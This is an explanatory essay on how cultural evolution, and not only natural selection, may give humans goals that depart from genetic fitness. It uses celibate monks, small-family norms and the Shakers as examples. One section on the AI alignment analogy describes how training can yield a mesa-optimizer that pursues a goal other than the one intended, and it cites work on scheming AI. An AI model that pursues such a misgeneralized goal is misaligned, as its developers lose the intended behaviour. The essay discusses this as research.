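# Cultural evolution as a second source of human goals that depart from genetic fitness

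## What is the puzzle about human goals and natural selection?

Many people pursue goals that do nothing obvious to spread their genes. A monk stays celibate for life. A revolutionary dies for a cause. A couple choose to have only one child because a second would mean giving up work they care about. Their reasons are easy enough to understand, but their choices are puzzling because natural selection produced the human mind, and selection preserves traits that help the genes behind them spread.

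Researchers have several explanations for the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness, and the choice among them matters in two fields. In the study of cultural evolution, which examines how ideas and customs vary, spread and die out, it affects how much of a person's religion or ambition researchers attribute to that person. In AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, humans serve as a precedent because natural selection shaped them, yet they came to want things other than genetic fitness. If cultural evolution also shaped what people want, it is harder to tell what the precedent implies for AI.

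### What natural selection favours

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive to breed. When these conditions hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common over generations, and the process involves no foresight.

An individual's offspring are only part of its genetic fitness, because its relatives carry many of the same genes. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed counting both. An individual's inclusive fitness measures its effect on the spread of its genes by adding its own offspring to the extra offspring its help allows relatives to raise, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness (*r*) is one half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins. Hamilton's rule, as set out in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild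 and West, 2026), is that selection favours an act of help when $rb > c$, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* the number the recipient gains. Selection therefore favours a man giving up one child to help his full brother only if the brother raises more than two extra children. Each child is counted once, so those extra children count towards the uncle's inclusive fitness and not their father's.

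Biologists still disagree about how generally inclusive fitness works. Wild and West were responding to a proposal to replace it, and Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, concedes to critics that real populations probably meet its assumptions only approximately. The puzzle remains despite this disagreement, because a vow of celibacy seems to reduce fitness on any of these measures.

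A single childless monk does not contradict natural selection, though. The kind of fitness that explains how traits evolved is a property of a type of design, averaged over all the animals that share it. The anthropologist Symons (1990) takes this point from the biologist Alan Grafen in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*. A disposition can produce plenty of descendants across ten thousand lives even if one of those people has none. The puzzle is that ideals like the monk's are common and long-lived, and that the people who hold them do not think of the missing descendants as a mistake.

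### Why selection builds drives

Selection works over generations, so it cannot adjust what an animal does from moment to moment. It can only leave the animal with mechanisms (hunger, lust, concern for status, attachment to children and companions) that usually led to acts that spread genes in past environments.

A general desire to spread one's genes would have been a poor substitute for specific drives such as a taste for sweetness. No early human knew that genes existed, and one who did would have had to predict how every meal and quarrel would affect descendants several generations later, whereas sweetness can be tasted immediately. Symons argues that, in sexual attraction, selection cannot have built men's minds to detect a woman's age directly, only to respond to visible features that reliably went with age. People cannot perceive fitness directly either, so their drives respond to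 things that used to accompany it.

Drives are therefore proxies for fitness, and satisfying them does not always increase it. Symons notes that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it still benefits anyone. His harsher example is the arrival of tobacco and cannabis among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. The fieldworker whose report Symons used had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Among the men, smokers tended to own less, and men who owned less were less likely to find wives. Symons sees no need to look for a hidden fitness benefit, since nothing in evolutionary theory implies that smoking should be adaptive.

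Some human drives are closely aligned with genetic fitness. Many people want children for their own sake and will do almost anything for the ones they have. Their concern is for the child, though, and hardly anyone wants the child's genome copied as an end in itself. Adoptive parents can be just as devoted to children who did not inherit their genes.

### "Not aimed at fitness" and "lowers fitness"

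Two claims about the monk are easy to confuse. The first, about his motives, is that he does not take the vow in order to spread his genes. The second, about the vow's effects, is that later generations contain fewer copies of his genes than they would have without it.

Whether a goal is aimed at inclusive fitness is a separate question from whether pursuing it lowers fitness. A forager with a sweet tooth wants the taste of honey, and the honey helps keep her alive to have children. A man who tries to leave as many descendants as he can may have more children than he can feed, and lose most of them. A non-fitness goal is one that is not aimed at inclusive fitness, whether or not pursuing it lowers fitness.

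The two claims also call for different evidence. We can tell what a goal aims at by asking what would make the person drop it. For example, we can ask whether the monk would pray any differently if he learned that his vow had doubled or halved the number of his great-nephews. To measure what a goal does to fitness, we have to count surviving children and relatives, then compare that count with what it would have been if the person had not pursued the goal. Raw counts are misleading. Symons points out that fever may well protect against infection even though the animals with the highest fevers leave the fewest young, because those animals were the sickest to begin with. Similarly, men who enter monasteries may already have had poor prospects of marrying.

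### The evolution analogy

The argument that alignment researchers draw from all this has three steps.

1. Over many generations, natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced humans, who plan and pursue goals, and inclusive fitness is not the goal they pursue.
3. Training an AI system also favours whatever scores well on some objective, so it too may produce a system that pursues a different goal.

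*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the "base optimizer" and a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal a "mesa-optimizer". In the analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. The paper's toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score equally well in training, and they behave differently only in a maze with blue doors. Sweetness corresponds to redness in the human case. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches much the same analogy, using contraception and overeating as examples.

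Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. They did not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. The online essay *A central AI alignment problem* goes much further, claiming that once an AI system's abilities carry over to domains far from its training, its alignment will predictably fail to carry over. Alignment writers dispute how strong a conclusion the human case can support, partly because of culture. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which uses a similar comparison, lists cultural accumulation and selection among memes (socially transmitted ideas) as confounding variables.

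The reason is that the three steps go straight from genes to goals and leave out everything that happened to the monk between his birth and his vow.

### Three ways to explain one monk

Suppose the monk is the younger son of a farming family. He enters the monastery at twenty, and his elder brother takes over the farm.

The young man may have reached his vow through reflection, which is a person's own reasoning about which of their desires and values to endorse, extend or give up. On this account, he sees no principled reason to limit his affection to his family, and he decides that lust and ambition get in the way of what he most values. His affection, fear of death and ability to plan came from natural selection, and he reasoned from them to the vow. If so, his commitment should weaken if he comes to think his reasons are bad. Some people should also choose celibacy without a tradition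 that recommends it, and careful thinkers in unconnected societies should agree to some degree. The monk's ability to recite good reasons would be much weaker evidence, since anyone who grows up in a tradition learns its reasons along with its practices.

The vow may instead have come to him from culture. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* defines culture as any information that people transmit by social learning, such as teaching and imitation. It includes languages, hunting techniques, rituals, norms and values. A cultural variant, such as lifelong celibacy or marriage at twenty, is a socially learned idea, value, norm or practice that has alternatives. Cultural selection occurs when variants become more or less common because people copy or keep some more than others, or because the groups that carry them survive. In Vallinder's simplest example, hunters use arrows of different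 lengths, some lengths bring in more game, and other hunters copy the men who succeed.

Genes almost always come from parents, but a cultural variant can also come from other adults or from peers, so a monk with no children can pass celibacy on to forty novices. On this account, a young man takes up celibacy because he lives near a monastery that has recruited successfully for centuries and he admires its abbot. Similar young men in districts without a monastery should mostly marry. Novices should adopt the vow together with the local dress, fasts and hours of prayer, none of which they worked out for themselves. The variants that last should be those that spread easily or help the institutions that carry them, whatever their effect on monks or their families.

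The vow may also not reduce how many of his genes are passed on, in which case the departure from fitness is only apparent. Birch sorts explanations of why a trait spreads by whether it benefits the individual's own reproduction, that of relatives, or both. If those benefits do not make up for the reproduction lost, some process other than fitness differences between organisms must explain the spread. A man who never has children can gain only through relatives. Suppose he would otherwise have raised two. For Hamilton's rule to hold, his brother, with the whole farm instead of half, must then raise more than four extra children, because a man is half as related to his brother's children as to his own. The parents are equally related to grandchildren by either son, so for them anything over two extra is a gain. Sending a son away could therefore help the parents pass on their genes even when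 going does not help the son pass on his.

This account predicts that families with a monk should have more surviving grandchildren than they would have had without one. The sons who take the vow should be those with poor marriage prospects, since they give up the least, and the vow should be rare where relatives gain nothing from it. These predictions need to be checked against data, because a hidden benefit is easy to imagine. Symons complained of researchers who responded to every apparently maladaptive behaviour by looking for some ad hoc reason why it might be adaptive after all.

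Suppose the records did show that a monk's vow of celibacy does not lower his genetic fitness, because it helps his siblings have more children. That might help explain why people are disposed to take such vows, but fitness still would not be the monk's goal, since he does not pray for the sake of having more relatives.

The same accounts apply to the other two examples, though some fit better than others. The couple may have reflected on what makes a life worthwhile, picked up a small-family norm from colleagues they admire, or invested so much in one child that they end up with as many descendants as their neighbours. The revolutionary's choice is harder to explain by a hidden genetic benefit, unless her death greatly raises the standing of her surviving kin.

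The accounts are also compatible. Guided variation occurs when individuals alter a cultural variant, through their own experience or reasoning, before passing it on. The founder of a monastic order may reason his way to a stricter rule, but whether anyone still lives by it three centuries later depends on recruitment, money and luck. We can ask which parts of the monk's ideal each process shaped, but it is probably a mistake to ask whether the ideal is really his own or his culture's.

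### What a second optimizer would be

An optimizer, in the broad sense used here, is any process that repeatedly favours some variants over others by a consistent criterion, even if it doesn't plan or represent a goal. Natural selection is an optimizer in this sense, and its criterion is inclusive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues define the word more narrowly, as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective.

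Culture would be a second optimizer if cultural selection also applied a consistent criterion over many rounds, and if that criterion differed from inclusive fitness. The criterion might be how readily people copy a variant, how long they keep it, or whether the groups that carry it survive. If beliefs came and went at random, culture would add only noise, and if people copied only what raised their inclusive fitness, it would select for the same thing as genetic evolution, only faster. One commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue about the analogy, uses machine-learning terms to describe how culture could be a second optimizer. In this view, genes set the brain's architecture and rewards, while memes are the dataset, which does more to determine the resulting mind and evolves much faster than genes do.

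What the monk's vow is evidence of depends on where it came from. If he reasoned his way from evolved drives to celibacy, then natural selection built his mind and his own reasoning led him to a goal that departs from inclusive fitness, much as the evolution analogy describes. If he got the vow from an institution shaped by centuries of cultural selection, then two processes produced his goal, and natural selection on genes does not explain the whole gap between that goal and inclusive fitness.

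## In what sense does culture select and optimize?

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, none of which has to involve genes. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* applies these three conditions to culture, where an "offspring" is a learner and a "parent" is anyone the learner learns from.

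Cultural variation is easy to find. One monastic order keeps silence, another allows conversation, and most people in the village outside marry. Novices inherit a way of life, in that they end up living much more like the monks who trained them than like strangers. Inheritance does not require exact copying. Vallinder imagines a hunter who averages the arrow lengths of the three most successful hunters. His arrows may match nobody else's, but their length still depends on the arrows of those three hunters. Researchers call learning from parents vertical transmission, learning from other adults of the parents' generation oblique transmission, and learning from one's own generation horizontal transmission. Variants differ in success because some attract more learners or because people keep them for longer.

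Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began to model these processes formally in the 1970s, using tools from population genetics and epidemiology. Their successors have not settled on one theory. In *Cultural evolution*, Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) describe the field as a patchwork of loosely related approaches in which researchers still use basic terms such as "social learning" in different senses.

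### What makes a variant more or less common

New variants come from mistakes and from deliberate changes. A novice who writes out the rule from memory and leaves out a fast day introduces a random error. If an abbot sees fasting monks collapse at harvest, relaxes the rule and teaches the relaxed version, he produces guided variation.

Once several variants exist, people's preferences about what to copy affect which ones spread. Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it contains. For example, people may choose to read the most disgusting of several urban legends and then pass it on.

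Conformist bias is a disproportionate tendency to adopt whatever is most common. Vallinder illustrates it with a shopper who finds that three of five review sites recommend the same headphones. A shopper who followed one of the five sites at random would buy that pair 60 per cent of the time, so a shopper is conformist only if they would buy it more often than that. Random copying leaves each variant's share unchanged on average, while conformity makes a majority larger.

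Prestige bias is a preference for copying people whom others admire. It is useful when skill is hard to judge directly, because other people have already put some effort into working out who is worth learning from. It can also lead people to copy a celebrity's taste in products. What people pass on can also depend on whom they are teaching. In the experiment in *Context congruence*, participants learned one way to solve a puzzle from an expert and another from a peer. They were more likely to pass on the expert's method when they taught a novice, but not when they taught a peer.

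A variant can also spread because the people who carry it are more likely to survive and pass it on. In 1860 a party of explorers crossing Australia ran out of provisions and made bread from the nardoo plant, which is indigestible and mildly toxic unless properly prepared. They did not know the elaborate procedure that local Aboriginal people used, and some starved. In a community that depended on nardoo, natural selection would favour the full procedure even if nobody had any preference about whom to copy, because people who skipped steps would be less likely to survive and teach. Selection can act similarly on whole groups, when those with certain norms outlast or absorb their neighbours.

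Finally, culture can change by chance, which is called drift. If only one of a village's three weavers knows a pattern and she dies before teaching it, the pattern disappears, however good it was. Drift matters most in small populations.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Applied to an ideal, it reads

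$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is 1 for a person who holds the ideal and 0 otherwise, so the average $\bar z$ is the share of people who hold it. Each person influences *w* learners, and $\bar w$ is the average of *w*. The change $\Delta z$ is the average *z* of a person's learners minus that person's own *z*. The selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar w$, is positive when holders have more learners on average than other people. The transmission term, $E(w\,\Delta z)/\bar w$, is positive when learners hold the ideal more often than the people they learned from.

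Suppose that 50 people in a community of 100 hold an ideal of lifelong poverty, and that each member of the next generation learns from one of these 100 people. Holders have 1.2 learners each on average and the others have 0.8, so 60 people learn from a holder and 40 from a non-holder. All 60 adopt the ideal, and 10 per cent of the other 40, or 4 people, reach it by their own reasoning. The share of holders rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

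By the equation, selection contributed 0.10 of that 0.14 rise and reasoning contributed 0.04. The average of *w* is 1, and the covariance, which measures selection, is the average of *wz* minus the product of the two averages, or $0.5 \times 1.2 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. The transmission term, which measures the effect of reasoning, is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.04$.

The calculation does not show how much of the ideal's spread came from culture and how much from individual thought, because the equation leaves out why learners chose their teachers. Suppose the holders had more learners because young people listened to both ways of life being defended and judged that poverty had the better case. The numbers would be the same, but the selection term would include those young people's judgement, and reflection would account for all of the 0.14. The transmission term could also involve no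 reflection, if the 4 converts had misunderstood their teachers.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, likewise argues that a preference for high payoffs can lead someone to copy the richest farmer, which is cultural selection, or to adjust his own methods until they pay better, which is guided variation. Mesoudi also cautions that the transmission term isolates what learners do to a variant only when selection is very weak and does not depend on how common the variant is. Conformist copying, which favors common variants, breaks the second condition.

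### Does a trend show selection?

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) uses the Price equation to argue that researchers see selection in culture too readily. In genetic evolution, the equation's transmission term is usually close to zero, because DNA copying is faithful and mutations do not tend towards what is useful. A steady trend towards better design in genetic evolution is therefore good evidence of selection. People, by contrast, forget, simplify and improve what they learn, often in the same direction.

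Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the generation before. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, and the graphs of the trend look almost identical. In the first version, selection caused the change because singers with simple, predictable songs attracted more learners. In the second, there was no selection. Learners picked teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes and filled the gaps with obvious ones. In the third, virtuosos with complicated songs attracted the most learners, but so much was lost in learning that songs still became simpler.

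The community with the ideal of poverty could behave like the virtuosos' pupils. If holders had 0.9 learners each and the others had 1.1, selection would lower the share of people with the ideal by 0.05. If 20 per cent of those who learned from non-holders reasoned their way to the ideal, transmission would raise the share by 0.11. The ideal would spread from 50 to 56 people out of 100 even though its holders had fewer learners on average.

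Other patterns are hardly more conclusive than a trend. Researchers have sometimes taken an S-shaped adoption curve, which starts slowly, accelerates and levels off, as a sign of selective copying. Mesoudi notes that individual learning can also produce this curve if people differ in how strongly they are inclined to change. Similarity between societies is ambiguous too. In his simulations, separate groups arrived at the same practice both when everyone's psychology pushed them towards it and when people copied whichever practice worked best and occasionally moved between groups. So if celibacy appears in many societies, that could reflect similar reasoning, similar unreflective biases, or selection combined with migration.

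Experiments can separate selection from the changes people make in transmission. In a transmission chain, each participant hears a story or learns an artificial language, reproduces it from memory, and passes the result to the next person. Everyone has exactly one learner, so selection is impossible. These chains still produce grammatical regularity, musical rhythms found around the world and simplified accounts of cause and effect, often within a few generations. Nettle takes this as a sign that transmission may produce most of the design in culture. Mesoudi replies that an experiment that excludes selection cannot show that selection is weak elsewhere. Eriksson and Coultas measured both processes with disgusting stories and found that people preferred to read the more disgusting ones and also made stories more disgusting when they retold them.

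The violin is the best historical case for selection that Mesoudi describes. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the sound holes in violins and their ancestors changed from circles to the modern f-shape, which greatly improved the sound. The changes in each generation were small enough to have been accidents of workmanship, and makers copied the instruments that happened to sound better. In the early nineteenth century, two makers, Savart and Chanot, tried to design better violins from scientific principles, but their instruments sounded worse and nobody makes them now. Centuries of copying had produced a design that individual makers could not have reasoned out.

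Bloodletting is closer to the opposite case. It appeared independently in many societies although it does not work. In experiments, people remembered stories about it better than similar stories about other treatments, and they sometimes turned a story about an accidental cut into one about bloodletting. Mesoudi concludes that selection probably matters most for things that are hard to work out or remember, such as complex technologies and political institutions, and that learners' own biases matter most for intuitive things, such as folk tales and folk medicine. An ascetic ideal could belong in either group. The idea that suffering purifies may be intuitive, like bloodletting, but a monastic rule with offices, property and training for novices looks more like a complex institution.

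The difference matters for whether culture is a second optimizer. If ideas drift towards whatever human minds find easy to think, and natural selection made those thoughts easy, then genetic evolution determines the direction of the change. Nettle argues that in such cases culture is only an intermediate step between evolved minds and behaviour. Violin-making is harder to explain that way, since no evolved intuition favours an f-shaped hole.

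### Is cultural change Darwinian?

Some critics reject the comparison with Darwinian evolution altogether. *Why Culture Isn't Darwinian* argues that natural selection solved the puzzle of how change can accumulate in a lineage when offspring do not inherit what their parents acquired. The puzzle does not arise for culture, because once one teapot had a handle, all teapots could have one. On this view, people have two systems of transmission, genes and culture, but only genes are a system of inheritance. A child inherits genes for repairing bone even if the parents never broke a leg, but cannot ski if parents and neighbours do not teach it.

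The distinction is real and explains why guided variation is much more powerful in culture than anything similar in genetics, but it is weaker evidence that selection is absent. Violin-makers acquired their skills during life, and people still copied the better-sounding instruments more often. Mesoudi also points out that Darwin thought animals passed on some characteristics acquired through use and disuse, so the objection would exclude part of Darwin's own theory.

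Nettle raises another objection that is more serious for measuring cultural selection. Counting a person's learners makes sense only if influence runs one way, from teacher to learner, but in conversation it usually runs both ways. For example, one scientist suggests an idea, a colleague drafts a paper about it, and then the first scientist sees a flaw and the colleague changes her mind. Neither scientist can be counted as the source of the other's opinion. The sounds of a native language come closer to inheritance, since children learn them early and mostly keep them, but moral and political views can change throughout life.

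One can treat songs or sermons, instead of people, as the things that inherit, because a later sermon can never influence an earlier one. But humans then become the environment in which sermons compete, and a sermon that draws a little on hundreds of others has no clear parents.

This means we may never be able to give the monk's vow a fitness value the way a biologist can count a finch's young. He may have argued with the abbot for years before taking the vow, and the abbot's views may have changed too. Those years of argument may still have favoured some ideals over others. An optimizer in the broad sense needs a consistent criterion and many rounds, and both are possible when people influence each other.

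### If learners rebuild what they learn

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others have developed this kind of criticism into a rival account, cultural attraction theory. In this account, a learner who hears some words or watches a ritual constructs an idea that makes sense of them, rather than receiving the idea directly from someone else. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that this process relies mainly on argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, none of which need have faithful copying as its function. When many learners rebuild an idea in similar ways, their versions cluster around particular forms, called attractors.

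Attraction theorists accept that culture evolves. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three nested kinds of model. The broadest, "evolutionary" models, cover any population of items whose relative frequencies change over time. "Selectional" models are a subset of these, and "replicative" models are a subset of the selectional ones. Claidière and his co-authors credit selectional models with substantial progress, but think they leave out the constructive part of learning. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* explains that attractors can have ecological as well as psychological causes, and that the theory counts as a cause anything that makes some transformations more likely than others. This breadth makes it harder to say what the theory rules out.

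Sperber and his allies argued that inaccurate copying leaves little room for selection to build anything up. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accept for the sake of argument that copying is inaccurate, but use three mathematical models to show that the conclusion does not follow.

One model of strong attractors places beliefs about the Moon on a scale from 0, where a person thinks the Moon has moods and aims, to 1, where the person thinks it is a rock. Mixed beliefs are awkward to hold, so a learner who meets one infers something closer to one end. The model also includes a weak tendency to learn from people nearer the "rock" end. In simulations with 200 people, beliefs quickly gathered at the two ends, and then the weak tendency slowly moved the population to the rock view. Strong attractors had turned a continuous range of beliefs into two distinct variants,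 and selection then favored one of them.

This works only if there is more than one attractor. *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* provides some evidence that there is. It used transmission chains to track how people describe their own group and another. By the tenth generation, the descriptions had gathered into four clusters, ranging from traits common in both groups to traits rare in both, and where a chain started was strongly related to where it ended. The analysis was exploratory, so the number of clusters is tentative.

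In another model, Henrich and Boyd assume that learners misread what others believe 20 per cent of the time. If each learner copied one person, errors would soon wipe out any tradition and leave the population evenly split between two beliefs. Suppose instead that each learner observes ten people and adopts what seems to be the majority belief. If all ten hold the same belief, the learner will misread about two of them but usually still identify the majority, so only about 2 per cent of learners end up with the wrong belief. A population can therefore preserve a tradition even when its members often make mistakes in copying it.

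Conformity may not be what preserves human traditions in practice. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* points out that conformist copying is widespread among animals, yet they don't show as much stable cultural variation as humans do. Its models suggest that people keep their groups distinct by enforcing norms on one another, although the modeled norms concern markers of group identity, not ideals in general.

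The last of the three models asks when a skill can improve over time even though no one copies it exactly. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. On average they fall short by an amount that depends on $\alpha$, but their attempts vary by an amount $\beta$, and a lucky few do better than the expert. The average skill then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where *N* is the number of learners. Skill improves if *N* is larger than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, a dozen learners are enough. If it is five times $\beta$, the population needs more than 83. Varied mistakes help, because they give the next generation a better best person to copy.

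These models show that selection and improvement can occur even when copying is inaccurate, which was the point in dispute. They do not show that ideals improve this way. The skill model assumes that learners can tell who is best. They can judge a hunter by the meat he brings home, but it is much less clear how they would judge whether one monk's ideal is better than another's. Henrich and Boyd say that some religious beliefs may have a large $\alpha$ and a small $\beta$, in which case we should not expect those beliefs to accumulate improvements.

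### How fast culture changes

If cultural change were no faster than genetic change, it would have had little time to redirect human goals. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the width of arrowheads and the length of longhouses, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Change looks faster over short intervals because reversals cancel out over long ones, so he corrected for interval length. A typical artefact dimension then changed by about 2.2 per cent in a year, against 1.5 per cent for an animal trait, and by about 42 per cent over a thousand years, against 6 per cent. Artefacts also changed faster when he measured change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years.

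A later study by the biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues found a much smaller difference in speed. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked traits in 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles, and found that these changed about as fast as Darwin's finches, two kinds of moth and a snail. Biologists had studied those animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades, so this pace is not slow. The animals also breed much faster than people do, so culture probably changes much faster than human genes, which is the relevant comparison for human goals.

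The pace also depends on what one counts. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching the top of the charts rose over three decades from roughly a dozen a year to about 40. Leroi explained his own result by saying that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same." Religious movements might behave similarly, with new sects appearing constantly while their demands on members change slowly, but none of these studies measured ideals or norms. Rapid change also doesn't show that culture is optimizing anything, since fashions can change quickly without a consistent direction.

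### What culture favours

Natural selection on genes has one criterion, inclusive fitness, whereas the cultural processes above have several, which can favour different things. Learners' biases favour what is easy to remember and understand, which helped bloodletting spread. Copying the best results favours what works, as it did with violins. Conformity favours whatever is already common, and prestige bias favours whatever admired people happen to do. Natural selection on carriers favours practices that keep people alive long enough to teach them.

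Even for a single variant, success can mean different things. Nettle gives the example of a populist policy that appeals to people when they first hear it but loses that appeal when they discuss it. The policy would look very fit in one social network and soon disappear in another, depending on how many people hear slogans and how many have long arguments.

To relate cultural selection to genetic fitness, Nettle replaces *z* in the Price equation with *g*, which measures how far a person does the things that lead to reproductive success in a given environment. If people with many surviving children are also the people others copy, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,g)$ is positive and cultural selection pushes behaviour towards genetic fitness. The covariance is negative, and the push is away from genetic fitness, if gaining influence leads people to have fewer surviving children. Evolved biases in learning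 may resist that push through the transmission term, but they won't necessarily be strong enough to offset it.

Culture can therefore act as an optimizer in the broad sense, but what it optimizes for depends on the tradition and the society. In the monk's case, conformity in a district full of monks would help preserve almost any rule they shared. Recruitment through admired abbots would favour rules that made people admire the abbots. A monastery that lived on gifts would do best with a rule that impressed donors.

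## How can an ideal that costs its holders children spread?

If children learned their ideals only from their parents, an ideal's spread would depend on its holders' fertility, much as a gene's does. Lifelong celibacy would vanish within a generation, and a preference for small families would dwindle more slowly. Oblique and horizontal transmission weaken this dependence, because a teacher, an employer or a friend can pass an ideal to somebody else's child.

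### How many recruits make up for missing children

In a population of constant size, the average adult leaves one child who grows up, since each couple leaves two. Suppose the holders of a rare ideal have *w* times that number of children, a share *v* of those children keep the ideal, and each holder wins *r* recruits from other families. For every holder in one generation there are then $wv + r$ holders in the next, and the ideal spreads if

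$$wv + r > 1$$

With purely vertical transmission, *r* is zero. Since *v* cannot exceed 1, *w* has to, so only an ideal that gives its holders more children than average can spread. (When a holder marries an outsider, half of the children they raise in the ideal count as recruits, won from the outsider's side.)

Suppose the holders of a small-family norm have 70 per cent as many children as other people (*w* = 0.7), and 80 per cent of those children keep the norm. A hundred holders have 70 children, of whom 56 grow up to hold the norm, so it spreads if the holders also recruit more than 44 other people (*r* above 0.44). That is less than one recruit for every two holders over a lifetime, which doesn't seem like much for people who have pupils, colleagues and younger friends. Because *w* is the holders' fertility relative to everyone else's, the norm's share of the population can rise even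 while the population shrinks.

A celibate order has no children, so *w* is zero and each member must recruit, on average, more than one person who stays. Some members can recruit far more than others. An abbot who trains forty novices makes up for thirty-eight brothers who recruit nobody.

### When the order is no longer rare

As an order grows, its members increasingly approach people whom other members have already won over. Let *p* be the order's share of the population, and suppose each member makes an average of *R* approaches that would each be enough to win a recruit. If these fall at random on the next generation, the average young person receives *Rp* of them, and the chance of receiving none is $e^{-Rp}$. Everyone else joins, so the order's share in the next generation is

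$$p' = 1 - e^{-Rp}$$

With *R* at 1.25, an order that starts with 1 per cent of the population grows to about 8 per cent after ten generations and 27 per cent after twenty (roughly 500 years). It then levels off at about 37 per cent, when a fifth of all approaches are wasted on people who are joining anyway. Couples outside the order would then need to raise about 3.2 children each to keep the population constant. With *R* at 0.8, the same order would shrink to about 0.1 per cent of the population in ten generations.

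A new order can also die out by bad luck even if *R* is above 1. If the number of recruits per member varies at random around 1.25, the same equation gives a single founder a 37 per cent chance of starting an order that lasts, and ten founders a 99 per cent chance. These calculations all assume that *R* stays the same for centuries, which is their least realistic part.

### The Shakers

The Shakers were an American Christian sect whose members gave up sex and private property. According to GetReligion, they grew by converting adults and raising orphans, who could choose at eighteen whether to stay, and peaked at about 5,000 members before the Civil War. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy*, no more than 1,000 remained by 1905, and the village at Canterbury had shrunk from 400 members to 100.

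If those fifty-odd years count as two generations, each member brought in, on average, less than half a lasting recruit. A shortage of outsiders cannot explain the decline, because 5,000 people were a tiny fraction of Americans. The recruitment rate must have fallen from above 1 to well below it.

Numbers from one village suggest that the trouble started before the peak. *Tyringham by the Numbers* (Paterwic, 2013) lists counts of the Shakers at Tyringham from censuses and the community's own documents. Subtracting the adults from the total gives the number of children.

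| Year | All Shakers | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 71 | about 45 | about 26 |
| 1820 | 92 | 73 | 19 |
| 1840 | 107 | 64 | 43 |
| 1855 | 77 | 37 | 40 |

The number of adults in the village began falling after 1820 and had halved by 1855. The total population still grew until 1840 because the village gained more children than it lost adults. Orphans added to the count on arrival, but they could help sustain the order only by staying as adults, and evidently too few did. Some adults may also have died young or moved to other villages, so these numbers don't give a clean estimate of *R*.

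Shaker leaders eventually chose to stop recruiting. Three eldresses closed the covenant to new members in 1957. *The Shakers Timeline*, from the World Religions and Spirituality Project, records that in 1963 the Shakers' leader, Emma King, urged the village at Sabbathday Lake in Maine to turn converts away too. The village refused, and from 1992 it was the only one left. After a death in 2017 it had two members.

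The inequality is nearly true by definition, so the Shakers barely test it, but they do show how misleading it can be to treat *R* as constant. Their history also suggests why some celibate traditions might last longer than others. If married villagers teach their children to revere monks, families can pass down admiration for celibacy without having fewer children, and some of those children will become novices. The Shakers expected every member to be celibate, so they had no married members to raise the next generation in the faith.

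### Teachers with few children

An ideal can spread without an organised order to recruit for it. Since the 1980s the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have argued that ordinary imitation can spread values that reduce fertility. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, suggest that selection on culture may even favour variants that help people win influential positions but reduce their genetic fitness. Such variants are often called "selfish", a metaphor that means only that they spread because of how people copy them, whatever the effect on those people's genetic fitness.

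Their main example is the modern professional. In passages from their book *Not by Genes Alone* quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they argue that people who put off marriage and children to invest in education have an advantage in competing for well-paid, high-status jobs. Those who get these jobs have more influence than other people over what the next generation wants, so the values that helped them succeed spread, and family size falls. Collins (2012), in *Maladaptive ideas*, quotes a similar passage in which childless professionals succeed culturally through their students, employees and subordinates.

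A small-family norm can spread if its holders are likely enough to become teachers. Suppose each child takes a value from either a parent or a teacher, and people who hold the norm have 70 per cent of the usual number of children. If a quarter of children follow a teacher, the norm spreads only if its holders are more than 1.9 times as likely as the average adult to become teachers. If half do, the threshold falls to 1.3 times. This fits Richerson and Boyd's claim that fertility fell partly because modernization increased learning from people other than parents.

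People can also influence others on subjects well outside their expertise. In one experiment, people heard an opinion about student activism from an expert on either activism or the Ming dynasty. They moved towards the expert's view equally often in both cases. Young people who admire a surgeon for her skill may copy her views on family life as well.

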